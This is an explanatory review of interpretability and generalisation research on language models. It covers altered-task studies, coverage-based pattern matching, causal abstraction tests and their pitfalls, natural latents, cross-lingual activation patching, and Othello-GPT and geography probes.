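An altered task can be difficult because it is rare or because its correct answer is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out to measure both effects in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks with only one correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

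One test used a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a sequence of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. The probability of the input also mattered, but less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones.

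"Embers of Autoregression" tested the effect of rarity by comparing tasks of about the same difficulty. One task was to decode text in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

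GPT-4 may still have had a method for decoding, because a model that shifts most letters correctly and fills in the rest with likely text would show the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues chose rare tasks because they needed errors to study, so their figures are not an estimate of how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) takes a similar middle position. It examines how models decode shift ciphers when they write out their reasoning, and finds signs of real reasoning alongside the effects of probability and memorisation. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, did much better than earlier models on many of the original tests but still showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

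### A definition of pattern matching

The altered-task studies mostly use pattern matching to explain failures after the fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define the term precisely enough to work out from the training data alone which new inputs pattern matching can handle. They reason that a learner can swap one fragment of an input for another if the two have always behaved alike.

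Here is a small example with four training items. Each has three input tokens and one output.

1. A B P → 7
2. C D P → 7
3. A B Q → 4
4. E F R → 2

The input C D Q is covered. The fragments "A B" and "C D" both give 7 when followed by P, and a learner that treats them as interchangeable can turn C D Q into A B Q, which is item 3, and answer 4.

E F Q is not covered. "E F" appears only before R, and no other fragment appears before R, so the learner has no evidence that "E F" behaves like any other fragment. It also has no evidence that R can be replaced with Q in "E F R", because no training items show Q and R after the same two tokens.

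Now suppose the hidden rule has two steps. It combines the first two tokens into an intermediate value, then combines that value with the third token. Suppose also that "A B", "C D" and "E F" all have the same intermediate value. The right answer for E F Q is then 4, and the training data contain both steps it requires, one in item 4 and the other in item 3. Many researchers would therefore count E F Q as an ordinary test question. But a learner that relies only on swaps can't find out that "E F" has the same intermediate value as "A B". A fifth item, E F P → 7, would supply that evidence and bring E F Q into coverage.

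The general definition applies to inputs of a fixed length, each with one correct output f(x). Let D be the set of training inputs, and let I be some of the positions in an input, such as the first two. Two fragments a and a′ share a context if D contains two inputs x and x′ that have a and a′ at the positions I and are identical everywhere else. The fragments are functionally k-equivalent if

- they share at least k contexts in D, and
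- f(x) = f(x′) in every context they share.

The substitution graph has a point for every possible input. A line joins two points if replacing a fragment with a k-equivalent one turns one input into the other. The k-coverage of D consists of the training inputs and every input connected to one of them by a chain of lines. The four-item example uses k = 1. With k = 2, C D Q would no longer be covered, because "A B" and "C D" share only one context.

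Requiring more than one shared context makes sense because two fragments can agree by chance. If there are 50 possible outputs and the second step is random, two fragments with different intermediate values will agree in about one context in 50, but in both of two given contexts only about once in 2,500.

### How networks behave inside and outside coverage

Chang and colleagues tested their account with a two-step task on 50 tokens. Both steps were random tables, so a network could not use arithmetic or grammar. They kept 70% of the entries in each table for training and withheld the rest, which left about 61,000 combinations of permitted steps. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 of these.

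They then scored each test input by the highest k at which it was still inside coverage. Inputs with higher scores reached high accuracy sooner, while those with low scores still lagged after very long training. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. With only 5,000 training items, coverage at k = 1 already included every test combination of permitted steps, but a single shared context was too little for the network to generalise reliably.

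For covered inputs, fragments with the same intermediate value produced clusters of similar activations in the network. The clusters were tighter when more contexts supported the fragments' equivalence. Inputs outside coverage did not form these clusters. Interventions confirmed that the network used the clusters to compute its answers.

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data pattern matching needs. Suppose a learner generalises only within k-coverage, and there are n different tokens. To master every new combination of permitted steps in the two-step task, it needs about n^c training items, where

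c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

if one ignores logarithmic factors. The exponent c is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. Experiments with different numbers of tokens gave 2.26, which means that doubling the number of tokens required nearly five times as much data. For a three-step task, the measured exponent was 2.58, or about six times as much data for each doubling.

These exponents stayed the same when the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger network does not make up for a lack of varied data when a learner depends on swaps. A Mamba network had an exponent within the predicted range for the two-step task.

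Pattern matching is even more limited when one token affects the output along two paths. Suppose the second token feeds into the first step and also directly into the second step. "A B" and "C D" may still produce the same intermediate value, but swapping them can change the output because the second step also uses B or D. Only fragments that also share the second token, such as "A B" and "G B", can safely replace each other.

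The networks performed poorly on this task even after training on 50,000 items, most of the possible combinations, and using 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96% accuracy, but its activations formed separate clusters for each second token, with no common cluster for the intermediate value. A researcher who looked inside the network for that value alone would probably not find it.

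Written-out reasoning reduces the amount of data needed. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to output the intermediate values before the answer, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, presumably because writing out each value turns a long chain into a series of single steps. Writing out the values only partly solved the problem of two paths. Accuracy improved but was still imperfect under conditions that gave perfect accuracy on the ordinary two-step task, and the activations still depended partly on the second token.

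### What success outside coverage shows

Coverage limits what a network can do by swapping fragments, but the network may have other ways to generalise. Chang and colleagues built their tasks from random tables to remove those other ways. Real tasks have many regularities that random tables lack. For instance, addition gives the same result in either order, so a learner that has picked this up can answer 46 + 37 after seeing 37 + 46, even if no chain of swaps connects them. A learner can also reuse one operation in several places, as the carrying program does when it applies the same rule to every column.

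If a model answers correctly outside coverage more often than chance would predict, that is therefore good evidence that it uses some mechanism other than pattern matching. This evidence doesn't show whether the mechanism is a general procedure or another rule of limited range. Inside coverage, a correct answer is equally consistent with pattern matching and a proper two-step computation.

The account also does not yet describe ordinary language, where inputs vary in length and often have many acceptable continuations. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may explain why a model that has learned that B is a parent of A can fail to infer that A is a child of B. Swapping cannot lead from one statement to the other unless the training data show that the two forms go together. They are interpreting other researchers' results here, since their own experiments all use artificial tasks.

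Outsiders also don't know what a commercial model was trained on. Wu and colleagues admit they can't be certain how rare their altered conditions were in GPT-4's training data. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a correct sum in base 9 falls inside or outside what those data cover.

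## When does an internal representation count as an abstraction?

By an abstraction, researchers usually mean an internal variable that keeps the information that matters to a task, drops the rest and plays a part in the computation. In a small example from the two-step experiments of Chang and colleagues, fragments with the same intermediate value produced similar activations, and the network used those activations to compute its answer.

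*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a larger example, which Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. One direction in the model's activations responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a phrase like "the colored bridge in SF", a description in another language or a picture. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't just a detector for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

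Such an extreme setting shows that the direction can affect the output, but is weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary text. The direction was found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. This method also needs a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the directions scored about as high on standard measures of interpretability as those from trained models. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned abstractions.

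### Copying a value from one run to another

Causal abstraction is an exact test based on the everyday idea of abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9.

The researcher begins with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation and writes it as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the hypothesis is that the network first stores the sum of two numbers:

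S = x + y, then output = S + z

An alignment then pairs each variable with a part of the network. Suppose it pairs S with L, a group of neurons in a middle layer.

The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves the activations at L, then runs it on a second input and replaces the activations at L with the saved ones. The rest of the second run continues as usual.

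For example, the input to change could be (1, 2, 3) and the input to copy from (4, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3). In the causal model, copying changes S from 3 to 9 and the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If L holds x + y, the network should also output 12. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the final total, the output would be 15, and if the network did not use L, the output would stay at 6.

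One match does not show that L holds x + y. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if L held y + z. Copying from (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because the output would be 12 if L held x + y but 15 if it held y + z. There are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network and the causal model agree on all of them, and a similar test locates z, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

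The test covers both parts of the everyday idea of abstraction. L has to keep the sum, or the output would be wrong. It also has to drop the separate numbers, meaning that copying from (4, 5, 6) and from (8, 1, 6) must have the same effect. A probe might still read the 4 or the 8 from L, but the later layers would not use the difference.

Networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

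accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the causal model's ÷ all swaps tested

A network that makes no mistakes can still have an interchange intervention accuracy below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The causal model has two internal variables, and each is tested with one swap for each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network disagrees with the causal model on 6 of these 32 swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

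Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a hard version of natural language inference, with sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". A model based on BERT got 88% of the test questions right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. They hypothesized that a network works out how matching phrases are related and then combines the results. BERT partly fitted this hypothesis, but the LSTM did not. So BERT, which followed the word-overlap rule after training on MNLI, learned something closer to sentence structure when trained on a different dataset.

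### Values spread over many neurons

A network may store a variable as a combination of activations, such as the sum of two neurons' activations, while those neurons also carry something else. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore allows the alignment to include a rotation. The researcher changes the coordinates so that the combination becomes a single coordinate, swaps that coordinate, and then returns to the original coordinates.

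In one task, which psychologists have also used with children and chimpanzees, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that a search over sets of neurons found no match for this method, and that a match appeared only after a rotation.

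Researchers train the rotation so that the swaps give the results the hypothesis predicts. It is therefore unclear how much of the success comes from the network and how much from the trained rotation.

### When any alignment will do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if the alignment may be any reversible function of the activations, however complicated. Some such alignment will then match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

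- The possible inputs form a list, even if it never ends, as strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for a language model, although the third can fail in theory. The result holds because the activations identify the input exactly, so a complicated enough alignment can act as a look-up table that maps each pair of inputs to activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the alignment performs. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

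A proof that an alignment exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they also tried to train one. Their main test with language models used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores only whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that to pick the name. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task. Yet with a small non-linear network as the alignment, the algorithm matched models of every size, and matched them perfectly when their weights were random. On the task with two pairs of objects, an untrained network reached over 80%.

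The researchers measured these scores on sentences they had kept out of the alignment's training. But when the test sentences also contained new names, interchange intervention accuracy was low. The alignment had learned something specific to particular names, and requiring it to work on new names would have revealed this.

### Limits on the alignment

The usual response is to allow only simple alignments. Geiger, Harding and Icard build this restriction into their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted alignments that the researcher has to choose. Most researchers choose linear ones, partly because later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can read. Geiger, Harding and Icard also knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained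 to repeat sequences do store some that way.

Sutter and colleagues are less sure, and cite evidence that some concepts in networks are not represented linearly. The dilemma in their title is that a linear alignment may miss a real abstraction, while an unrestricted one will find abstractions everywhere. Their own results give linear alignments some support. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear alignment scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model could do the task, whereas a linear alignment improved roughly as the model did. They find this suggestive but admit they can't formally justify why. Researchers had the same argument earlier about how complex a probe may be, and did not settle it.

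Even allowing only rotations can be too permissive, as two small networks show. Network A has one neuron that holds x + y and another that holds z, and it outputs their sum. Network B has one neuron that holds x + y − z, which it never uses, and another that holds x + y + z, which it outputs. Rotating network B's two neurons recovers x + y, up to scale, but it would be odd to say that network B gets its answer by first storing x + y.

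But in network B the two neurons add up to 2(x + y), and the second minus the first is 2z. For (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 0 and 6, and for (4, 5, 6) they hold 3 and 15. Suppose an investigator copies the sum from the second run, 18, and keeps the difference from the first run, 6. The neurons then hold 6 and 12, and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Apart from a change of scale, network B is network A with its axes rotated by 45 degrees, so a test that permits rotations can't distinguish them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network each variable is represented.

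According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), one group argued in 2024 that such a match is an illusion because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Another group replied that genuine representations can also involve such directions.

*Parasite Features* describes a wider version of the problem. If one direction in a network separates inputs by some property, and another, unrelated direction changes the output, a linear alignment can join the two. Swaps will then make it look as if the property controls the output. In Pythia 1B, an alignment only slightly more flexible than a rotation connected the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the verb was singular or plural, as if English speakers said "the man is" but "the woman are". This mistake is harmless because no one would believe it of a competent model.

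The same thing happened with a hypothesis that many people would believe, that a model carries the one when it adds. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and it answers 91 for 27 + 64. If it carries the one, copying the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible alignment could.

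The researchers then deleted the two directions that the alignment used. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model seemed hardly to need them, though this is not conclusive because networks sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The researchers could also train an alignment in which the supposed carry changed the answer by some amount other than ten. Llama may still represent a carry somewhere else, but someone who looked only at the swaps would have reported a carry that the model does not appear to use.

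*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes control, where changing some activations steers the output selectively, from natural use, where the unmodified model relies on those activations. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) looked for directions in Qwen2.5-7B that represent how authoritative a source is. Using more directions improved the results of swaps on new facts about colours, but the extra directions failed comparisons with shuffled labels and random directions. These comparisons were useful checks because they showed that the improvement was not specific to authority.

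### Natural latents

Causal abstraction tests a variable that a researcher has already thought of. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which variables all good predictors of the same world should share. A latent is a variable that a predictor uses but doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural for two observed things, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

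- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

In practice, both conditions usually hold only approximately.

Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. Let X₁ be the first 50 tosses and X₂ the last 50. The two halves are related, because mostly heads in the first half makes heads likely in the second. But if you already know the kind of coin, knowing the first half doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds. Redundancy almost holds, because the majority in either half identifies the kind of coin with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of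 error.

The redundancy condition rules out variables that keep too much information, such as a full record of all 100 tosses, which also meets the mediation condition but can't be reconstructed from one half. The mediation condition rules out variables that drop too much information, such as a constant, which is trivially redundant but doesn't explain the relation between the halves.

The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The mediator must contain all the information the two halves share, and that includes any redundant variable. So if two systems make the same predictions about the tosses, and each explains the link between the halves with some latent, then either latent is enough to recover the kind of coin. This holds even if one system is a short formula and the other is a huge neural network.

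Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other system could use the first 50 tosses as its latent, since they trivially satisfy mediation. A variable that is certain to be recoverable whatever latent the other system uses must therefore be recoverable from the first 50 tosses and, by the same argument, from the last 50.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 is tossed in two batches of 1,000. The variable of interest is whether heads came up more often than tails. After seeing one batch, an observer has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

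Applying this to language models is harder. Two systems have to agree both on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and some sets of observations have no natural latent. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nearly agreeing on predictions is not enough. It constructs two agents with nearly the same predictions but very different natural latents by mixing two situations in slightly different ways. In one situation, two strings of a million random bits are always identical, so the string itself is the natural latent. In the other, the strings are unrelated and share no information. This is a serious limitation because real models only ever agree approximately.

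Wentworth and Lorell mention signs that separately trained networks develop similar representations, but they report no experiments on language models. Robert Adragna, who has worked on the question in a research fellowship, points out that a dataset seems to contain a huge number of natural latents. For example, every subset of a collection of dogs has something in common, and the theory doesn't predict which of these latents a model will learn. For now, natural latents are a precise proposal about what an abstraction is, but there is very little evidence about whether language models have them.

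### The same meaning in another language

Translation is a promising place to look for variables of this kind. A reader can recover the same meaning from a sentence or its translation, though many details of the wording differ. A model could translate by using a separate dictionary for each pair of languages or a representation that the languages share.

*When Meanings Meet* (2026) tests for a shared representation with a method called cross-lingual concept patching. A prompt gives five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate, such as the Spanish word for "mill," to be translated into English. While the model processes this prompt, the researchers replace some of its activations with ones saved from a different prompt. If the model then outputs the other prompt's concept in the language the current prompt asks for, the copied activations carried the meaning without determining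 the output language.

In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), researchers saved activations while a model copied a Japanese word and inserted them while it translated a different Japanese word into English. An ordinary bilingual model output the English translation of the copied word 39.8% of the time. A model trained with the paper's method, which uses translated summaries, did so 58.8% of the time, and a variant that did not put the summaries in front of the text did so 37.2% of the time.

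These are averages over swaps that began anywhere in the first 15 layers, and the swaps worked only when they began early. A swap at the start is almost the same as replacing one Japanese word with another in the prompt, and the model can then translate as usual. Some of the successes may therefore reflect ordinary translation rather than a representation that both languages share. The gap between training methods is also hard to interpret without knowing how well each model translates.

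Other studies use different controls and standards of success. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) repeats its swaps with activations from an unrelated sentence. If those change the output language just as well, the swap transfers a choice of language but no content. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests whether models trained separately, each on one language, develop compatible representations. It copies the representation of a country from one model into another and counts any rise in the probability of that country's capital as a success. This standard is much easier to meet than producing exactly the right word, so percentages from studies using these two standards are not comparable.

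Researchers have run similar tests within one language. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives models an active sentence followed by an unfinished passive one, such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". It then copies activations from this run into one where the first sentence is about an actor. In early layers, the copy is effective at the word for the person who sees, and in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. The information evidently moves to the position where the model has to produce its answer. But a model could complete the second sentence by naming the person that sentence hasn't mentioned yet, so success doesn't require a shared representation of active and passive sentences.

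*Beyond Language* (2026) compares English prose with mathematical notation and computer code in five models. It replaces the activations at the last token of a mathematical or code prompt with those from English prose, then checks how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stay the same. On average, 65–73% stay the same for mathematics but only 16–22% for code. The authors conclude that models represent statements and procedures differently. However, a swap that had no effect would leave all ten tokens the same, so the high figure for mathematics could mean either that the inserted activations carried the same content or that they made little difference. Swapping in a different concept, as the translation studies do, would help distinguish between these explanations.

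## What must be found inside a network to say that it has a world model?

It is harder to show that a network has a world model than that it has a single abstraction, because a world model has to represent the state of whatever produced the data. For ordinary text that could be almost anything, so researchers have done much of this work on a board game, where they know the exact state after every move. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves in 2022.

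### Learning a game from lists of moves

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, one with black discs and one with white. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place each new disc so that it encloses one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own. All the enclosed discs change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

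A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, such as E3 or F4, not the discs' colours or the flips. A disc can change colour many times, so working out who holds a square in the middle of a game requires tracking which discs each earlier move flipped.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. It learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. A second version learned from a much smaller collection of championship games. On unseen games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

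Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games, and retrained the network. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen.

### Finding the board and editing it

For each layer, Li and colleagues trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

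| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for whether the probe computes the board itself. A program can compute the board from the moves, so a powerful enough probe could do the same using any activations that preserve the moves. The nonlinear probe evidently couldn't, because it failed on the untrained network. Its 1.7% error rate on the trained network therefore depends on computation that the trained network has already done.

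On average about half the squares are empty, and the list of moves makes it easy to tell which. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 25% of the time, which would explain why the probes had roughly that error rate on the untrained network.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activations z in small steps until the probe read the altered board:

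z′ = z − η ∂L/∂z

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and η sets the step size. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because otherwise later layers bring back information from activations that the edit didn't change.

If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's top N predictions should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted illegal moves in the top N, and legal moves missing from it, as errors. In 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is particularly good evidence, because the network can't have learned the legal moves in those positions from any training game.

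Editing one square at a time also showed which squares affect a prediction. In the version trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that make the predicted move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about good moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for black, white and empty reached only 75%. This is a simpler explanation for the earlier failure of linear probes, which had suggested that the network represents the board in a complicated way.

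A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Now suppose that the activations hold m and t, and that a linear probe computes

score = am + bt + c

The disc is black when m and t are both +1 or both −1, and the scores for these two cases add up to 2c. It is white in the other two cases, whose scores also add up to 2c. So no choice of a, b and c can make the score higher for both black cases than for both white ones. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can multiply m by t.

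The better labels also made it simpler to edit the board. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The linear result also reduces the concern that a flexible probe had computed part of the board state itself.

### How a successful probe can mislead

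Probes for language have the same problem in another form. A probe could score well at labelling nouns and verbs by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, even if the activations contain nothing about the word's role in the sentence. The control task with random labels, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is meant to catch this. Each word keeps one random label, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs. Comparing the two tasks gives the probe's selectivity:

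selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have used irrelevant cues. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

The control has its own weaknesses. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task rather trivial and unlike language, and best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests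 suggested the opposite.

Researchers can check a probe's result by training another probe, either on the same network with randomised labels (a control task) or on an untrained network with the real labels. The untrained network is the better comparison for Othello, because the state of a square depends on many moves together and a probe can't predict it by memorising a label for each token.

### Criteria for a world model

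Three members of the Othello-GPT team, Li and colleagues, proposed a set of criteria in 2025. They split a network into two parts. The first, f₁, turns an input x into activations z, and the second, f₂, turns z into an output. The input comes from a world in some state w through a process α, such as writing down the moves of a game. The network contains a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world and g reads that description off the activations. Both functions have to be simple. In practice g is usually linear, and φ is something a person can readily understand. The equation needs to hold only approximately, since few networks do anything perfectly.

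Without the limit on g, the definition would be trivial, because any function of the activations would count as a model of something. With a linear g, Othello-GPT meets the definition if φ(w) describes each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty", but fails if φ(w) has to use "black" and "white". A negative result may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description.

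The world model must be **learned**, meaning that no equally simple function h of the input x may give the same answer, h(x) = g(f₁(x)). This excludes cases where the world model was already in the data, which are more common than one might expect. For example, in a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single measurement can contain the state of the whole system.

In Othello-GPT, whether a square is occupied fails this condition. Outside the four centre squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token appears in the list of moves, which a linear function can check. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention step alone identifies empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. Disc colour is different because the discs a move flips depend on the whole position. The comparison with an untrained network supports this indirectly, and Li and colleagues recommend that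 kind of comparison when the input and the activations differ greatly in size. A linear probe trained on the moves themselves would test it directly.

The world model must also be **emergent**, meaning that there is no simple function h of the output for which h(f₂(z)) = g(z). This excludes cases where the task itself requires the model. For example, we would expect a network trained to judge whether reviews are positive to represent whether they are positive.

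Othello-GPT probably meets this condition, because it outputs only probabilities for the next move. Occupied squares and empty squares where a move would be illegal should both get almost zero, which leaves too little information to recover the board. This is inferred from the rules of Othello, and the main experiments of 2022 and 2023 did not include a probe trained on the output to test it. Tiny differences between near-zero probabilities could still carry traces of the board.

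**Causal.** The rest of the network has to use the representation, which excludes information that a probe can read but that has no effect. The strong version requires the world model to determine the whole output, so that f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for some function φ₂. The weaker version requires it to determine only some aspect of the output that varies:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Here h selects that aspect. Li and colleagues illustrate the weaker version with a network from 2017 that generated product reviews one character at a time. Setting a single neuron to 0 made the reviews negative and setting it to 1 made them positive, but the neuron didn't determine which character came next.

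The board edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT meets the weaker version, but it is doubtful that it meets the strong one. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network seems to have another way to find legal moves. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, averaging 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so the network may well use both methods.

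The last term, **local**, limits the claim to some set of world states rather than excluding a trivial case. Li and colleagues suspect that a local world model is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. The edits that produced impossible positions suggest that Othello-GPT uses its board representation beyond the games it learned from. But the probes become less accurate near the end of the game, so the representation is not equally good everywhere.

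The criteria are deliberately weak. A network can meet all of them and still compute the board with a patchwork of narrow rules.

### Maps of space and time

The "learned" condition is hardest to settle for the maps found in real language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of unseen places and 84% of the variance in year of death. They explained only 36% of the variance in coordinates for places within New York City.

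Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own work. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn one pair of coordinates for each country, and its predictions would form a decent map even though the model doesn't represent where any country is.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this share averaged 7% with every country included and 16% for places in the left-out country. Guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to get a left-out country's relative position right but not its absolute position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has learned geography.

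They also have some causal evidence that Llama-2-7B uses a representation of time. Holding one of its neurons at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book, though this is a small test compared with the Othello edits.

Li and colleagues had warned that word counts may already contain such maps. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by repeating the probe experiments with static word vectors such as fastText's, which stay the same in every context. One version averages the vectors of the words in a name. Another uses a vector for the particular place, based on the words around links to its Wikipedia article and on the articles it links with. On the places that have such a vector, the results were:

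| Source of the prediction | Variance explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation with latitude within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word vector (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Vector for the place | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
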